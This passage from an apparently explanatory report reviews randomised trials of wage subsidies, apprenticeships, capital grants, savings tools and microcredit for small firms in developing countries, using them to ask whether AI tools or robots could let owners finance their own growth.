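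Only 24% of owners hired anyone under the scheme. During the subsidy, 27% of comparison firms had a paid worker, and firms offered the subsidy were 14 percentage points more likely to have one. This gap disappeared within two years of the subsidy's end. Sales and profits did not detectably rise during the subsidy, though the results were consistent with anything from an 11% fall in profit to a 19% rise.

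De Mel and colleagues estimated that each extra worker raised monthly profit by 2,600 to 3,300 rupees, less than the 4,000-rupee subsidy. If so, owners would have lost money by keeping the worker at the same wage once the subsidy ended, which fits the wave of departures just afterwards. The estimate is imprecise, but when the researchers asked owners who had hired nobody why, 43% said another employee would not be profitable and 27% said the business did not need one. Only 13% were worried about managing an employee. This was during a boom, with the economy growing by 8 to 9% a year.

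The subsidy's one lasting benefit was that owners offered it were 5.4 percentage points more likely to still be in business for themselves three to four years later.

These results suggest that the rule about wages is too favourable to the robot. Three quarters of the Sri Lankan owners turned down a full-time worker at half the wage, and a robot in Lilongwe would match that offer only if its price fell to about $1,800. Some owners may have disliked the paperwork or the visits, or expected trouble when the subsidy ended, and none of those worries would apply to a robot. But many said they had no work for another worker.

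Over the four years after the subsidy ended, its effect on staff numbers was about half a worker larger among manufacturers, such as tailors, carpenters and food producers, than among shops and service firms. De Mel and colleagues did not design the trial to compare sectors, but their survey results are consistent with this difference. Manufacturers thought another worker would need 41,000 rupees of extra equipment and stock to be fully productive, while other owners thought it would take more than 100,000.

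### Apprentices in Ghana

Hardy and McCasland (2022), in *Are Small Firms Labor Constrained?*, studied firms that mostly make things. In Ghana, young people usually pay a fee to become apprentices, and many can't afford it. A government programme placed unemployed young people with small firms in garment making, hairdressing, welding, carpentry and blocklaying without the fee. It paid the firms nothing. Each apprentice listed the firms they could reach and were willing to work for, and a lottery assigned them to one, so some firms got more apprentices than others by chance. The study covered 755 firms and 621 apprentices.

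For each apprentice the lottery assigned, a firm's monthly profit rose by about 10% and its workforce grew by about half a worker, because only about half of the assigned apprentices actually worked there. If the whole gain came from apprentices who showed up, each raised profit by roughly 20%.

The gain in staff lasted for two years, but by then Hardy and McCasland could no longer detect a gain in profit. Some of the owners were also receiving money from a second study by that time, which makes the later results harder to interpret. The firms were larger and better managed than usual, and their owners had shown an interest in taking on apprentices. Hardy and McCasland therefore take the result to show that some small firms are short of labour, but don't claim that most are.

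They think that owners lacked a way to tell good recruits from bad ones. In their survey, 85% of owners said the entrance fee was meant to show that an apprentice was serious. The programme's long delays and repeated meetings did the same job, since only keen applicants stuck with it. A robot would avoid this problem, because an owner can find out what a model does before buying it. But apprentices have a big advantage for a poor owner, because their pay is low and varies with the firm's revenue, so they cost less in a bad month. A robot's loan repayments stay at $417 a month even when demand for clothes falls.

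So a robot could most plausibly start self-financing growth in workshops with more orders than they can fill. A vegetable seller who waits for customers most of the day gains almost nothing from extra labour.

### Do cheaper robots favour rich countries?

Owners who never buy a robot may still be affected by robots through trade and interest rates. In the model in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022), rich countries gain more as robots improve, even if everyone can use the same technology. This is because the rich country is more productive, so its wages are higher and it already uses more robots. "Robots" here means any machine or software that can stand in for labour.

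The data on industrial robots fit this starting point. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 10% higher wages had about 17% more robots per manufacturing worker. This is only a correlation, and high-wage countries also have more factories where robots can work.

Alonso and colleagues describe two further ways for poor countries to fall behind. Investors may move money to rich countries, where the new robots bring higher returns, which leaves less for investment at home and can lower income for a time. If this raised the Lilongwe workshop's loan rate from 2% to 3% a month, the robot's cost would rise from $22.10 to about $26.40 a day. Poor countries also tend to export goods that use a lot of unskilled labour. If robots can make those goods, their prices fall, and in one version of the model a poor country's income falls permanently. An owner who sews for export is much more exposed to this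 than one who alters clothes for neighbours.

These results come from a deliberately simple model. In its basic version, incomes rise in both rich and poor countries in the long run, but the gap between them widens, so a poor tailor could end up better off in a more unequal world.

The usual reply is that poor countries won't wait long because prices keep falling. Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, halving about every thirteen months. If machine costs generally fell that fast, a tenfold disadvantage would delay adoption by less than four years instead of ten, and the cost of the robot in the Lilongwe example would match the worker's wage in about two years.

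The average overstates how fast any one robot is getting cheaper, because Unitree has added smaller, simpler models like the R1. An owner needs to know what a day's useful work costs, and nobody has a good measure of that for small workshops. The investment bank William Blair puts the current cost of a humanoid at $100,000, seven times the Shenzhen manufacturer's figure, and expects it to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 once production grows. The bank thinks running one could cost less than $10 an hour by the early 2030s, compared with the Lilongwe worker's wage of about 83 cents an hour.

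Even cheap robots may be slow to reach low-wage workshops. Latham-Proença points out that if manufacturers can't make enough robots for everyone, buyers in high-wage countries will outbid the rest. A Seattle employer who saves $200 a day with a robot can pay far more for it than a workshop that saves $6.70 a day.

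## What small firms earn on extra capital

Once an owner has an AI adviser, her extra profit would usually go into ordinary things such as stock, cloth or a sewing machine, so the loop depends on r, the return to capital. Economists have measured r directly by awarding small grants by lottery and comparing the winners' profits with the losers'. None of the trials below involved AI, but they are evidence of what reinvested profit could earn and how long the gain would last.

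### The Sri Lankan lottery

In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) followed 408 owners in southern Sri Lanka who had no paid staff and less than about $1,000 of capital, not counting land and buildings. Half ran shops, mostly small groceries, and half made or repaired things such as clothes, lace and bicycles. The researchers visited every three months for two years from April 2005. They also held a prize draw, presented as thanks for answering the survey, in which 228 owners won $100 or $200. Half the winners got cash to spend as they liked. The others chose goods for the business, and a research assistant met them at the market and paid.

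The prizes were big for these businesses, whose median owner had about $180 of stock and equipment and made about $30 a month. Winners mostly bought more of what they already had. Of the goods they chose, 57% were stock or raw materials and 39% were machinery or equipment. Cash winners had put 58% of the money into the business by the next visit, two thirds of that into stock. Only three winners changed what they sold.

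Winners' monthly profits rose by about 5.4% of the grant. Part of that gain came from extra work, because owners who won the smaller prize also worked four to six more hours a week. After subtracting a value for that time, de Mel and colleagues put the return on capital at 4.6% to 5.3% a month, or 55% to 63% a year. Banks and microlenders were charging about 12% to 20% a year after inflation, so the average owner would have gained by borrowing. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.3% estimate runs from roughly 1% to 10% a month.

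This figure is a gross return, like the r in the growth formula, because owners do not usually subtract wear on equipment when they report profit. De Mel and colleagues cite estimates that equipment in small Indonesian firms loses 8% to 14% of its value a year. If equipment loses 10% a year, or about 0.8% a month, an owner earning 5% a month would need to reinvest about a sixth of that return to replace the lost value, much less than the 40% in the tailor's example. Theft and spoiled stock would raise the share.

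An ordinary survey would have missed at least half of this return. Comparing firms with more and less capital gave 2.6% a month, half the lottery's figure, and tracking the same firms over time gave almost zero. Researchers usually worry that surveys overstate the return, because able owners tend to have more capital. De Mel and colleagues think the estimates were most likely low because owners can't say accurately how much capital they have, and these errors hide its link with profit.

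### The first hundred dollars and the next

The $100 prize raised monthly profit by 7.6% of the prize's value, and the $200 prize raised it by 4.5%. If these estimates are exact, the second $100 added only $1.40 a month, less than the $2 a month it would lose to wear in the tailor's example. But the difference in returns could be due to chance, so the Sri Lankan data are also consistent with a constant return.

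Evidence from Mexico points more firmly to returns that fall as capital grows. McKenzie and Woodruff (2008), in *Experimental Evidence on Returns to Capital and Access to Finance in Mexico*, gave cash or stock to a small sample of retail firms with under $900 of capital and found returns of 20% to 30% a month (250% to 360% a year). Their earlier survey of Mexican microenterprises, which did not assign capital by lottery, had found returns of about 15% a month among firms with less than $200 invested and 3% to 5% a month among those with more than $500.

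Suppose an owner reinvests 30% of what her capital earns and loses 2% of the capital to wear each month. Her capital grows by 2.5% a month if it earns 15% a month, but shrinks by 0.8% if it earns 4%. If her return falls as she adds capital, she could buy her first few tools out of profit and then stop growing well before she had $1,000 of capital, even if she made no mistakes.

The Sri Lankan firms were small despite their high returns. The median business was five years old. If its owner had earned 5% a month over that time, lost 0.8% a month to wear and reinvested the rest, her capital would have grown almost twelvefold, so she would have needed only about $15 at the start to reach $180. Most owners clearly had not grown their capital this way.

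### Men, women and ability

The average return combines very different results for men and women. Men's monthly profit rose by $7.35 for each $100 of grant, while women's did not rise. De Mel and colleagues also predicted each owner's return from the owner's characteristics, and the predicted return was below the market interest rate for about 60% of the women and just over 20% of the men.

In another paper on this gap, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff found that women invested none of the smaller grant in their businesses, and that the gap was wider in trades where most owners are women. They attribute some of the gap to how households divide their money, since it was narrower in more cooperative households. Many savings groups and the Indian drone scheme are mainly for women, so a return measured on men would overstate what such groups could expect from a pooled purchase.

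More able owners also gained more. Each extra year of schooling added about $1.60 a month to the gain from a $100 grant, and each extra digit an owner could repeat from memory added $3.80. Owners in richer households gained less, probably because they could already pay for most of the stock they wanted.

De Mel and colleagues used these patterns to test why owners had left such good investments unmade. If owners were holding back because they feared a loss, the most cautious ones should have had the highest returns, but the researchers found no such link. A shortage of money fits the pattern better, and 93% of owners named lack of finance as an obstacle to growth, against 34% who named lack of demand. So in Sri Lanka, at least among the men, a typical owner lacked money more than anything else. A lack of customers does not seem to have been the main limit at this scale, though most owners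 had little money to test this.

### How long the gain lasts

If each gain financed the next, the gap between grant winners and losers should widen. In Sri Lanka, the $100 grant added about 547 rupees a month in the first year and 488 in the second (100 rupees were worth about a dollar). If winners had reinvested everything and grown at the tailor's 3% a month, the second figure would have been about 780. The data can't rule that out, because the second-year estimate is consistent with anything from nothing to about 1,050 rupees.

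The researchers followed up four and a half to five and a half years after the grants and published the results in the journal *Science* in 2012. Men who had won a grant were about ten percentage points more likely to still be in business and made $8 to $12 a month more than men who had not. Women again showed no lasting gain. The average grant was about $136, which would have added $10 a month at the men's original rate of return, so their gain had stayed roughly the same.

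The extra income lasted longer than the growth formula predicts for a grant. In the tailor's case, half the extra income from a gift of stock would have gone in a little over four years. The Sri Lankan men kept theirs, so they must have replaced what wore out. But they did not reinvest enough to keep growing. Growth of even 1% a month would have turned the extra $10 a month into about $18 after five years. A permanent raise of about $10 a month is an excellent use of $136, but it is a one-time gain.

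### Uganda's head start

In 2008 the Ugandan government gave thousands of young people about $400 each to start skilled trades. They applied in groups with a written plan and spent most of the money on tools and materials, so the scheme resembles the first step of the loop, except that the government paid. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez surveyed applicants who did and didn't get the money after two, four and nine years.

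After four years, the grants had raised hours of work by 17% and earnings by 38%. Women gained about as much as men, which suggests that the gap found in Sri Lanka may not be a general rule. After nine years, the gain in earnings had disappeared. According to *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020), recipients' investment levelled off while people without grants raised their incomes through their own businesses and casual work. The World Bank's policy brief on the study, *Uganda* (2019), adds that recipients still had more durable assets and were still more likely to work in a skilled trade.

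When a group that was behind catches up, that is strong evidence against compounding. If each dollar of capital always earned the same, as in the version of the growth model where growth never stops, two groups that reinvested the same share would grow at the same rate. A group 38% ahead in year four would still be 38% ahead in year nine, and the gap in dollars would be wider. The gap can close only if the leaders slow down or the others find a faster way to grow. Both seem to have happened in Uganda.

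The gap also closed faster than falling returns alone would explain. With the tailor's figures, a 38% lead would have shrunk to about 15% after five more years. Part of the reason may be that the others caught up through wages, which need no capital. A few people's businesses may also have kept growing, which the average would not show.

This does not mean the grants were wasted. If the gain at four years had held since the start and then shrunk evenly to nothing by year nine, a winner would have earned back the $400 as long as that gain was at least a little over $5 a month. She also had the higher income while she was young, perhaps when her children were small. The people without grants eventually reached the same income without a donor, which is a kind of self-financing, but it took them years longer. A useful AI tool might likewise help an owner reach sooner an income she would have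 reached anyway.

### Fifty thousand dollars in Nigeria

Perhaps $100 or $400 is too little to turn a stall into a growing firm. McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, studied Nigeria's national business plan competition, YouWiN!, which gave winners about $50,000 each. The best plans won outright, and a lottery among the other semi-finalists allocated a further $34 million, enough for about 700 grants. Over five years of surveys, lottery winners were more likely than losers to start a firm and keep it going, and they had higher sales, profits and employment. After three years, winning had raised the chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points (McKenzie 2015, an earlier version of the paper).

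That is a real change in the kind of business, since the most common firm size in developing countries is one person. McKenzie's explanation is that the grants let owners buy more capital and hire more people. Hiring lets the tailor's business produce more than one person can sew, at least for a while.

It would be hard to reach the same point by reinvesting returns. Even if the tailor's return never fell and she reinvested all of it, she would need over eleven years to build up $50,000. The Nigerian result is good evidence that some owners can run much larger firms, but much weaker evidence that they could have paid for the expansion themselves.

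These owners were also hard to identify in advance. David McKenzie and Dario Sansone later tried to predict the competition's top performers from a large amount of data on each applicant, with the help of machine learning, but had little success.

### What the neighbours know

Neighbours may be better at predicting which owners would profit most from extra capital. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested this in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* with 1,345 owners in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Their businesses were much like the Sri Lankan ones, with under $1,000 of capital and no permanent paid staff. The researchers put the owners into groups of about five neighbours and asked each member to rank the others by how much extra profit they would make from a grant of 6,000 rupees, or about $100. A lottery then gave the grant to a third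 of the owners.

The average winner made extra profit worth 9.4% of the grant each month. For owners whom the neighbours had placed in the top third, the return was 24% to 30%. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis for the Institute for Replication, and their tables allow a comparison of all three groups. The last column adds an illustration, with owners reinvesting 30% of the return and losing 2% of their capital a month to wear:

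| Neighbours' ranking | Extra household business profit a month, in rupees | Return on the grant a month | Monthly growth in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 1,454 | 24% | +5.3% |
| Middle third | 270 | 4.5% | −0.7% |
| Bottom third | 152 | 2.5% | −1.2% |
| All owners | 564 | 9.4% | +0.8% |

Only the top third's return is clearly above zero. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), an earlier draft with slightly different averages, could not rule out a return of zero in either of the other groups. The loop therefore works very well for a third of owners and fails for the rest, although the average return would suggest that it just about works for everyone. Even the top third's 5.3% is a rate for the first $100 or so, and nothing in the trial suggests that it would continue at $1,000.

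Owners in the top third tended to be better educated, younger and wealthier. Before the grants, the men among them made about 7,300 rupees a month, compared with about 4,900 for men in the bottom third. In the Kenyan trial, the AI adviser also seemed to help owners more if they were already doing well. If both results are right, the same kind of owner benefits most from money and from advice.

Masetto and Ubfal also found that the rankings worked mainly for men. They estimated that men in the top third made extra monthly profit worth about 33% of the grant, compared with about 1% for women. The estimate for women is rough because they made up only 40% of the owners, and it rises to about 14% when measured by household income. The profit figures cover every business in the household, so they should include gains from a grant that a woman passed on to her husband's shop.

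Masetto and Ubfal also found a coding error in the original analysis. After the correction, facts that a surveyor could collect, such as education and assets, predicted returns somewhat better than the neighbours did. Predictions that used both were better still, so the neighbours knew something the surveyor's data missed. This is unsurprising, since group members visited one another about 22 times a month.

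#### When the ranking decides who gets the money

The researchers told half the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the rankings would help decide who got grants. When grants were at stake, the link between rankings and true outcomes was 24% to 35% weaker, because people favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. Small payments for truthful answers made the rankings of other people twice as accurate. The payment formula compared each person's answers with those of the rest of the group, so the researchers could pay people without waiting a year to see who was right. Having people rank their neighbours in public also doubled accuracy when the rankings were only for research, but it made no difference when grants were at stake.

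A savings group faces the same choice when it decides who gets the first tool. If the first phone or machine goes to the member who would earn most from it, the pot can fill faster, because her extra profit can go back into it. But members would have a strong incentive to judge one another inaccurately. Drawing lots avoids relying on their judgments, though it gives the tool to someone in the third of members who would earn most from it only one time in three.

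### Why $100 of stock is different from an AI subscription

A return of 5% a month, or 24%, is hard to apply to an AI tool, first because of depreciation. A shopkeeper who buys $20 of rice and sells less than she hoped still has most of the rice, but if she buys a month of an AI subscription, she has nothing left at the end of the month.

| | $20 of stock | $20 monthly subscription | $39 phone with a free assistant |
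|---|---|---|---|
| Value left after a month | about $19.60 | nothing | about $37.40 |
| Extra monthly profit needed to break even | $0.40 | $20, plus data and time | about $7.50, including data and time |
| Extra profit at the Sri Lankan rate of 5% | $1.00 | no comparable estimate | no comparable estimate |

In the growth formula, a subscription has a δ of 100% a month, so it needs an r above 100% a month. An AI assistant could achieve that by winning a $150-a-month business two good extra orders, but a return on stock can't be used to predict whether it will.

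The owner also has to compare the subscription with the stock she could have bought instead. If she put the same $20 into stock every month for a year, she would have about $215 of it after wear, which would earn nearly $11 a month at 5% a month. She could then stop adding money and keep the income, as long as she replaced what wore out. A free assistant compares much better because it takes no money away from stock.

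Second, buying extra stock takes very little new judgment. Nearly all the Sri Lankan winners bought more of what they were already selling to customers they already had. An AI adviser proposes changes that the owner has to judge, and a bad price cut loses more money than a slow-selling sack of rice. An assistant that answers customers or writes listings requires less judgment from the owner, but it is only useful to those who sell through messages or online.

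Third, money and advice address different shortages. The Sri Lankan return was high because owners knew what to buy but couldn't afford it. Free advice doesn't fix that, though an assistant that helped an owner collect debts or waste less stock would free up some cash. More able owners also earned more from the same grant. If a good assistant could substitute for some of that ability, it would raise an owner's return on stock as well as her profit. The gain could be large, since four extra years of schooling were associated with about $6 more a month from a $100 grant in Sri Lanka. But schooling is also associated with contacts, confidence and family background, which an assistant doesn't supply. GiveDirectly's planned comparison of cash alone with cash plus a chatbot could show whether an adviser raises the return on capital.

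## How much profit goes back into the business

The Sri Lankan owners who earned about 5% a month on extra stock could have grown quickly without credit by reinvesting their profit, yet most of their businesses had stayed tiny. Lack of credit is only part of the explanation, according to the Financial Access Initiative's *What's Next*, because several studies found that easier credit was not enough to make small firms invest more.

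According to the growth formula, an owner who earns 5% a month on her capital has to put back only 16% to 40% of that profit to make up for ordinary wear. If her business doesn't grow, either her household takes most of the profit, or she loses more capital than ordinary wear accounts for, or an extra dollar of capital earns far less than the average return. Researchers have found evidence for all three.

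### Saving instead of borrowing

In theory, owners can make up for a lack of credit by saving their profits. *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions* (Moll, 2014) models an economy of entrepreneurs who differ in the quality of their ideas and can borrow only against what they already own. Someone with a good idea but little money starts small and builds up capital by saving from her profits. In the long run, these savings can replace credit almost entirely, but only if her advantage lasts, because saving takes time.

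The owners in Moll's model save a great deal. Their assumed preferences lead them to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year. If that fraction were 5%, the tailor would take home less than $4 of the $45 that her capital earns each month and reinvest 92% of it. Her capital would grow by 2.6% a month and double in a little over two years. If her advantage lasted only a year, her capital would grow by just over a third in that time.

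In a 2011 draft, Midrigan and Xu also concluded that saving works well. In their model, fitted to data on individual plants, efficient firms quickly save enough to outgrow their borrowing limits. Even in a modeled economy with no outside finance, having capital in the wrong firms lowers productivity by at most 5% to 7%. Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the results of such studies as mixed.

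Moll's model leaves out purchases that owners can't make in small pieces. He notes that someone far short of the price of a machine may choose not to save for it, even if it would pay well. The model also assumes that owners decide alone what happens to the profit, though in practice relatives often have a say.

### Cash and goods in Ghana

*Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect* (Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) tested whether money stays in a business. The study followed 793 owners without paid staff in Accra and nearby Tema. A lottery gave 198 of them 150 cedis (about $120) in cash and another 198 business goods of the same value, which the owner chose and a research assistant paid for. The grant was worth nearly as much as the median owner's stock and equipment.

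Most owners who received goods chose stock or materials, which they could have sold off within a month and spent on something else. If they treated goods and cash alike, both should have had the same effect. They did not:

| Owners | Extra monthly profit from cash, in cedis | Extra monthly profit from goods, in cedis |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 or less, could be chance | 35 to 50 |
| Women with low starting profits | No clear gain | 2 to 5, could be chance |
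| Women with higher starting profits | No clear gain | 77 to 96 |
| Men | 5 to 29, uncertain | 28 to 60 |

The ranges come from different analyses of the same data. The researchers call the pattern a flypaper effect, after the idea that money sticks where it hits.

Much of the women's cash went to the household. Women who won cash spent about 120 cedis more per quarter than women who won nothing, and gave about 8 cedis more to people outside the household. The 120 is probably too high because a few owners reported very large sums. Without them, the estimate drops to 76, which is still half the grant. Profit from a new tool would also arrive as cash, so the cash grants are a better guide than the grants of goods to how owners would use it, although people may spend a prize more freely than their earnings.

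Among the 62% of women who started with low profits, the goods did not clearly raise profits either, even though the whole grant went into the business. Fafchamps and colleagues think these businesses had already reached the size that suited them. If so, the women were right to take the money out, and the loop would fail whatever share they reinvested, because r is too low.

The women with higher profits did have room to grow, so Fafchamps and colleagues looked for reasons their cash had not stayed in the business. They built one index of self-control, from questions about saving and patience, and another of pressure to share with family. Owners with the most self-control gained about as much from cash as from goods, and cash was no less effective for owners under more family pressure. The researchers had not planned these indices in advance, and they call this analysis exploratory.

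They also wrote an equation for how household claims affect growth. In its simplest form, a business that has capital k this month has

k + (1 − a)·π − b

next month. Here π is the month's profit, a is the fraction of each dollar of profit that the household takes, and b is a fixed sum that it takes regardless. Suppose capital earns 10% a month after wear, and the household takes 40% of that plus $6. An owner with $100 of capital earns $10, hands over all of it and stays where she is. With $200 she reinvests 30% of her earnings, and with $400 she reinvests 45%. With $60 she earns $6, owes the household $8.40 and has to sell stock to pay it. So a very small firm can have a high return and still never grow, because school fees and rent do not shrink with the business.

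Three years after the grants, owners who had received goods were still making about as much extra profit as in the first year, 31 to 43 cedis a month, or 21% to 29% of the grant. If they had reinvested a third of it at the same return and lost 2% of the capital a month to wear, the extra capital would have grown more than fivefold in three years. So either they reinvested only about a tenth, enough to cover wear, or further investment earned a much lower return than the grant did.

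### Whose business gets the money

Some of the money that leaves a woman's business goes into another business in the same household. Bernhardt, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Household Matters*, studied borrowers of a lender in Kolkata, India, which lent only to women. The lender gave randomly chosen groups two months before their first repayment, and the rest two weeks, so some women had more cash free to invest. Three years later the researchers asked about every business in the household:

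| Whose profit | Change from the longer wait |
|---|---|
| Women who were the only owner at home | +70% to +81% |
| Women with another owner at home | No clear change |
| The other owners in those homes, nearly all men | +44% to +50% |
| All businesses in the household together | +43% to +48% |

The same researchers reanalysed the Sri Lankan grants, from which women had seemed to gain nothing. Women who were the only self-employed person in their household earned extra monthly profit equal to about 7% of the grant, close to the men's figure. This estimate is based on about 70 women and barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

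In Ghana, researchers could check whether husbands' businesses really were the better investment, because goods tended to stay in the business that received them. In households with several businesses, women earned less from the goods than men did, which suggests that moving the money made sense. But men who were the only owner at home also showed no gain from the goods, which this explanation doesn't predict, since they had no other business to put them in.

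In the version published in 2019, Bernhardt and colleagues could not reject the possibility that household income rises equally whether a man or a woman receives the money. A survey of the woman's stall alone would therefore understate how much the household reinvests. But a savings group collects from the woman, so if it buys her a tool and the extra profit goes into her husband's shop, she still owes the next instalment and may have to ask him for it.

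### Somewhere safe to keep the money

Half of the Ghanaian owners used a susu collector, who typically picks up a deposit every day and returns the money at the end of the month, keeping one day's deposit as a fee. People who pay for this must find it hard to keep cash at home.

In *Savings Constraints and Microenterprise Development*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) tested how a safe place to save affects a business. They offered free village bank accounts to randomly chosen market vendors and bicycle-taxi drivers in a small Kenyan town, and compared them with others in the sample of 250. The accounts paid no interest, and withdrawals under $8 cost 50 cents. Even so, 87% accepted, and 41% used the account at least twice in six months.

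After four to six months, market women with an account were investing 38% to 56% more a day in their businesses, though the estimate is very imprecise. The drivers' investment did not change; their only regular investment was about $1 a day in repairs. The women's private spending also rose, by 37%, so they put more money into the business but not necessarily a larger share of what they earned. Dupas and Robinson couldn't tell whether that share rose, because the sales records were too poor to calculate profits.

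A larger trial in Uganda varied how borrowers received their loans. *Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money* (Riley, 2024) covers 3,000 women in Kampala who borrowed from BRAC, a large development organisation. A third received the loan in cash, a third received it in cash along with a mobile-money account labelled for the business, and a third received it directly into such an account. Eight months later, women in the last group had 15% more profit ($18 a month) and 11% more business capital ($70) than those paid in cash.

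The account alone had no effect. Only 13% of the women with an account ever deposited their own money in it, even though deposits were free and nearly all had used mobile money before. Among women who received the loan in cash, business capital did not change over the eight months, while household possessions grew by $200, more than half the value of the loan. In focus groups, women said that husbands asked for the cash, so they preferred to spend it quickly on something they valued. In a game with real money, more than half chose $2 they controlled themselves over $8 for their husband. Riley found the largest gains among women who had reported strong family pressure, and no difference by self-control, the opposite of the Ghanaian result.

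Fiala, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Resisting Social Pressure in the Household Using Mobile Money"*, found in the trial's published data that over 87% of the women were in comparison groups that did not match on the characteristics Riley said she had used to form them. Most of these women seem to have been left over after the matching, and nobody has documented how they were assigned to treatment. It may still have been by lottery, in which case the basic comparison is sound. The comment also notes that Riley had not planned to measure "capital", which adds stock and equipment together. When the two are measured separately, the gain in equipment holds up, but the gain in stock, which makes up about 80% of these businesses' capital, could be due to chance.

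The profit gain is also surprisingly large. An extra $18 a month from $70 of capital would be a return of 26% a month, five times the Sri Lankan figure. Women may also have bought stock at better times because they still had cash on hand, or the true gain may be smaller.

### Small profits that owners pass up

Some opportunities need almost no money. Kremer, Robinson and Rostapshova used a wholesaler's records to see which shops in western Kenya ordered just too little to get a bulk discount. The median shop missed at least some chances to earn more than 100% by ordering slightly more. For example, if a shopkeeper orders $95 of goods and would get 1% off at $100, the larger order costs $99, so she would pay $4 more for $5 more stock.

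Family pressure is unlikely to explain a missing $4. Kremer, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Biases and Firm Behavior*, found that shopkeepers who avoided even small gambles held less stock, and those who were better at maths held more. The researchers suggest that many owners dislike a small loss much more than they like an equal gain. These are only associations, though, and shopkeepers with more stock may be better at maths because they get more practice.

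Owners also overlook losses they could easily prevent. In a trial by Lori Beaman, Jeremy Magruder and Jonathan Robinson, summarised by J-PAL, small Kenyan firms were losing sales because they ran out of change. Surveyors asked owners about this every week without teaching them anything, yet the owners began to keep more change on hand, and profits rose by 5% to 10%. This was most likely because the questions reminded them of the money they were losing.

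### Illness, bad seasons and closure

Owners may use profit for other things or earn none, and they also lose capital they already have. In Kolkata, more than three quarters of the women borrowers who ran a business reported a birth, a death, heavy rain or a flood in the previous month. Heavy rain can ruin a week's trade for someone who sells on the pavement. If a tailor's capital grew by 1% a month, it would be 27% larger after two years, but losing a fifth of her stock to one illness would undo nearly all of that growth.

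*Small Firm Death in Developing Countries* (McKenzie and Paffhausen, 2019) combined sixteen surveys of more than 14,000 firms in twelve countries and found that 8.2% of firms closed each year. Younger and less profitable firms closed more often. An earlier draft gives a yearly rate of 8.3% and says that half of all firms close within six years. Those two figures agree only if the 8.3% is a share of the original firms, because losing 8.3% of the remaining firms each year would close about 40% in six years.

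McKenzie and Paffhausen tested three explanations for why small firms close: competition and bad luck, owners finding better work, and trouble at home that affects the business. Each fits some groups of firms. An owner who closes her stall to take a factory job may be better off, and some owners later start another business, so closing does not always destroy the firm's capital. If it always did, closures would add about 0.7 percentage points a month to the average loss. Trials can easily miss losses from closures. Writing for the World Bank, McKenzie reported that only 13 of 35 published trials with small firms gave a closure rate or studied closure as an outcome.

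### The growth rates that follow

No trial measures s directly, but the evidence suggests a rough range. The Ghanaian owners may have put back as little as a tenth of what the goods earned them. At the other end, the Sri Lankan cash winners had put 58% of their prize into the business within three months, though that was a windfall and not monthly profit. For losses, 0.8% a month is wear on equipment alone and 2% is the tailor's figure. A rate of 3% adds either the risk of closure or one illness every two years like the one above. With a return of 5% a month, capital then grows or shrinks each month as follows:

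| Share of earnings reinvested | Losses of 0.8% a month | Losses of 2% | Losses of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3% | −1.5% | −2.5% |
| 30% | +0.7% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| 60% | +2.2% | +1.0% | 0% |
| 92%, as in Moll's model | +3.8% | +2.6% | +1.6% |

In the best realistic case, a household reinvests 60% of its profit, with losses of 0.8%, and the business grows about 30% a year. The household would need unusual discipline and luck to keep that up.

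The average grant in Ghana earned about 15% a month. At that return, reinvesting 30% of the profit would produce growth of about 34% a year, even with losses of 2% a month. But the three-year survey found no growth in the owners' extra profit.

### Could an AI assistant raise the share?

None of these trials used AI, so we have to infer its effect on reinvestment from the reasons owners reinvest so little. Reinvesting more would speed up growth considerably. If the tailor reinvested 60% of what her capital earns instead of 30%, her monthly growth would rise by 1.5 percentage points, ten times the gain from a tool that raised her return by a tenth.

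An AI assistant looks most promising for helping owners earn the small profits they overlook. It could calculate bulk discounts and ask every Monday whether the shop had enough change, a reminder that the Kenyan surveyors gave by accident. This would mostly raise profit rather than the share reinvested, although an owner who records her sales could also see how much of the week's cash she needs for restocking. In Ghana, women with higher profits were more likely to keep accounts, but nobody knows whether the accounts helped.

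Reminders alone may not get owners to save. The Ugandan women with an empty labelled account already had a reminder of sorts, and almost none used the account. It seems to have helped when money arrived in the account without anyone having to move it. A payment app could do the same without AI by setting aside a fifth of every sale, but it would not reach a stallholder whose customers pay in cash.

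To save 60% instead of 30%, the tailor would also have to take home $13.50 less a month, about a tenth of what she lives on. For many owners, saving more would not pay off later, since extra stock did not raise profits for most of the Ghanaian women. An assistant that urged every owner to reinvest more would give those women bad advice. To avoid that, it would need to find out how much they earned from their last purchase of extra stock.

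## What microcredit trials found

An owner who can't save enough for her next tool might borrow the money. Microcredit, or small loans to people whom banks turn away, is the closest precedent for the loop, because its promoters also expected small sums to start self-financing growth. A poor owner would use the loan to buy stock or a tool, earn more, repay the lender and end up with a bigger business. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize for this idea. By 2017 the world's microlenders had more than $102 billion on loan, according to VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* (2019).

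Microcredit is in one way a stricter test of self-financing than the cash grants in Sri Lanka and Ghana, because borrowers have to repay the money. But they don't have to spend it on a business. Two years into a large trial in Hyderabad, India, only about half of the borrowers had a business, and 63% of those who did had spent some of the loan on it. The average effect across all households with access to loans may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a stallholder who borrows to buy a tool.

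### What the loan has to earn

A typical borrower joins a group that meets every week. She gets the money all at once and pays it back in about fifty equal weekly instalments, starting within a week or two. If she repays in full, the lender offers her a larger loan.

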